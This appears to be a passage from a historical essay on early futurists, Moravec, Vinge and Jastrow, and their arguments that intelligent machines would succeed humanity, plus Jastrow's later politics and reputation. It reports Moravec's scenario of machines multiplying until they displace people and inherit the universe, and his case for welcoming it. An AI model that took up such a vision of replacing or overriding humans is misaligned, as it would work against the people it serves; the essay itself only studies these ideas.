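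Moravec was as overconfident about dates as Jastrow. He thought that machines equal to human beings might appear in about ten years, and that fifteen years later they might cost no more than a pocket calculator. But *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* has a better argument from biology than Jastrow's. Jastrow put intelligence at the top of a ladder, whereas Moravec drew a branching tree and pointed out that intelligence had appeared on several separate branches. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, a tiny creature with a simple net of nerves, yet an octopus in a film he cites worked out how to pull the cork from a bowl to reach a lobster. Crows and ravens do their cleverest thinking with parts of the brain that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that if undirected evolution had produced intelligence more than once, designing it could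 not be impossibly hard.

This reasoning doesn't require a trend towards intelligence, so Gould's examples of insects and bacteria don't count against it. One weakness is that evolution had billions of years and whole oceans of animals to work with, so what was easy for evolution can still be hard for engineers. Moravec compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and people managed it once they had engines with enough power for their weight. He thought AI also lacked power, and that with enough of it "anything will fly".

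He also explained how machines could displace people without a war, a process Jastrow had only illustrated by comparison with mammals and dinosaurs. Even machines no smarter than people would be cheaper to make and maintain, would not tire, and could work in space without air, food or pressurised houses. Their owners would set some of them to work improving the design of the next generation. In space, settlements with more machines and fewer people would grow faster and would soon make up most of the intelligent activity in the solar system.

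Suppose a settlement starts with equal numbers of people and machines, and the machines double every year while the people double every 25 years. After 25 years, the human population has doubled and nobody has harmed it, but there are 17 million machines for each person. Moravec expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero in this way, until a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" inherited the universe.

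Moravec also gave reasons for welcoming this, whereas Jastrow had mostly expressed admiration. He argued that people are biologically bound to die and already place their hopes in their children and culture, so they should be glad to see their culture become as capable as possible. In his view, a culture that held back its own growth would eventually meet a virus, asteroid or invader it could not handle. The machines could preserve the information in human minds and genes and bring back living people if a suitable occasion arose, though nothing would oblige them to consider any occasion suitable.

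### *Mind Children* and the later futurists

Jastrow had given the subject only his closing chapters, but Moravec (1988) made his case in a whole book, *Mind Children*, which covered robotics, the transfer of minds and the replacement of biology. German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese translations followed between 1990 and 1992, along with an Italian one. *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* all reviewed the book within three months, according to *Book Reviews of Mind Children*, a page on a Carnegie Mellon robotics website.

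A referee for the publisher asked Moravec to give full references "so that readers can follow his tracks". The referee's letter, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), has the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy in its file name. The referee also asked Moravec to credit the science-fiction story *Waldo* for one of his devices, a mechanical hand that multiplies the force of its user's hand. The published *Mind children* (1988) has a five-page bibliography. A mention of Jastrow there could show that Moravec had read him by 1988, but not that the main ideas came from Jastrow, because Moravec had written them down by 1978.

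In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of Moravec's book for *The New Yorker*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) treated the coming "postbiological" world as Moravec's vision and did not mention Jastrow. He quoted Moravec's remark that it was easy to imagine human thought "freed from bondage to a mortal body", which would have sounded familiar to Jastrow's readers, since Jastrow had imagined a mind free of the weakness of the mortal flesh. But as Roszak had pointed out, this wish is thousands of years old, so Moravec could have expressed it in similar words without having read Jastrow.

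Leithauser enjoyed Moravec's book, but his objections to it also apply to Jastrow's. He objected that Moravec assumed a machine can duplicate a mind, which was the point in dispute. He also thought Moravec ignored the possibility that mortality shapes human life so deeply that an immortal person would not be human. Leithauser suggested that humanity may therefore make itself extinct by becoming immortal. He thought art would suffer too, because people understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* partly through a fear of death that they share with those who lived before them.

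The subject got a name a few years later, when Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human ones and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He expected this between 2005 and 2030. His notes and further sources run to 30 items but do not include Jastrow. Among them are Good, Moravec's *Mind Children*, a good deal of science fiction, and *The End of Man?*, a tale about computers taking over society that another physicist, Hannes Alfvén, wrote under a pen name.

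Vinge expected events to move much faster than Jastrow did. Like Good, he thought machines would design better machines on ever shorter timescales. He remarked that developments people had put off for "a million years" would probably happen in the next century. He did not say whom he meant, but Jastrow had given that figure for the arrival of the new species. Vinge also argued that no government could stop the process, because advances in automation bring such an advantage that banning them only ensures someone else gets them first. He and de Garis agreed on this, and both had thought about it harder than Jastrow had.

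Vinge's view partly resembled the partnership between people and computers that Jastrow took from Kemeny. He thought that linking people and computers more closely might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, and he proposed human-computer teams for chess, art and research. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. Even then, he doubted that a mind that had grown for thousands of years would feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

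### Missile defence, climate and Jastrow's reputation

Leithauser observed in the same review that popular science books lose their urgency month by month, and that within a few years their owners can stop feeling guilty for not having read them. *The Enchanted Loom* was especially vulnerable to this because it put dates on its predictions. By 1995 readers could see that no computer was about to match the brain and that nobody had heard from another planet. The failed predictions cannot fully explain the book's loss of urgency, since Moravec's forecast of about ten years had failed by then too. But Moravec kept working on robots and published new estimates, while Jastrow had turned to other subjects.

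In March 1983, sixteen months after the book appeared, President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles. Many physicists thought it could not work. Jastrow became one of its leading scientific supporters, defending it in the magazine *Commentary* and in a book, *How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete* (1985). In 1984 he, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative research group in Washington whose first cause was missile defence.

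Jastrow then turned to climate change, where he disagreed with James Hansen, his successor at the Goddard Institute, which Jastrow had founded. In 1988 Hansen told a Senate committee that human beings were already warming the Earth. The following year Jastrow, Seitz and Nierenberg published a report for the Marshall Institute that attributed much of the warming so far to changes in the sun. Later evidence firmly contradicted this claim. Historians have mostly remembered Jastrow for his position in this dispute. He is a leading figure in Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history of scientists who cast doubt on evidence about smoking, acid rain and global warming.

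This might have made later writers on AI reluctant to name him, but none of those who omit him gives that as a reason. There are simpler explanations. Jastrow had no laboratory or students in AI, and he coined no term that others needed. Writers could cite Good as an early source for runaway machine intelligence, since he had the idea first and stated it more exactly, and Moravec for robots and mind transfer, since he had a whole book on them. Robert Geraci and Simon Robinson's 2019 account of apocalyptic ideas about AI also leaves Jastrow out.

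Jastrow was better known for *God and the Astronomers*, which had drawn attention by arguing that the Big Bang raised a religious question that many scientists disliked. A notice in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Authors* (1979) presents him as a skilful explainer of astronomy who was happy to challenge entrenched attitudes, in this case his colleagues' discomfort with a universe that had a beginning. Readers who knew his writing on the origin of the universe may have taken his argument about silicon brains as another provocation.

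Afflictor, the blog that reprinted parts of the *Penthouse* interview, describes Jastrow both as "a staunch supporter of the Singularity" and as a denier of man-made climate change. The first label is an anachronism, because the interview took place fifteen years before Vinge's essay. It also doesn't fit Jastrow's argument, which describes steady progress with people doing all the designing, while Vinge considered runaway progress essential. The label shows how a modern reader who comes across Jastrow's argument by accident can take him for a member of a movement whose main writers hardly mention him.
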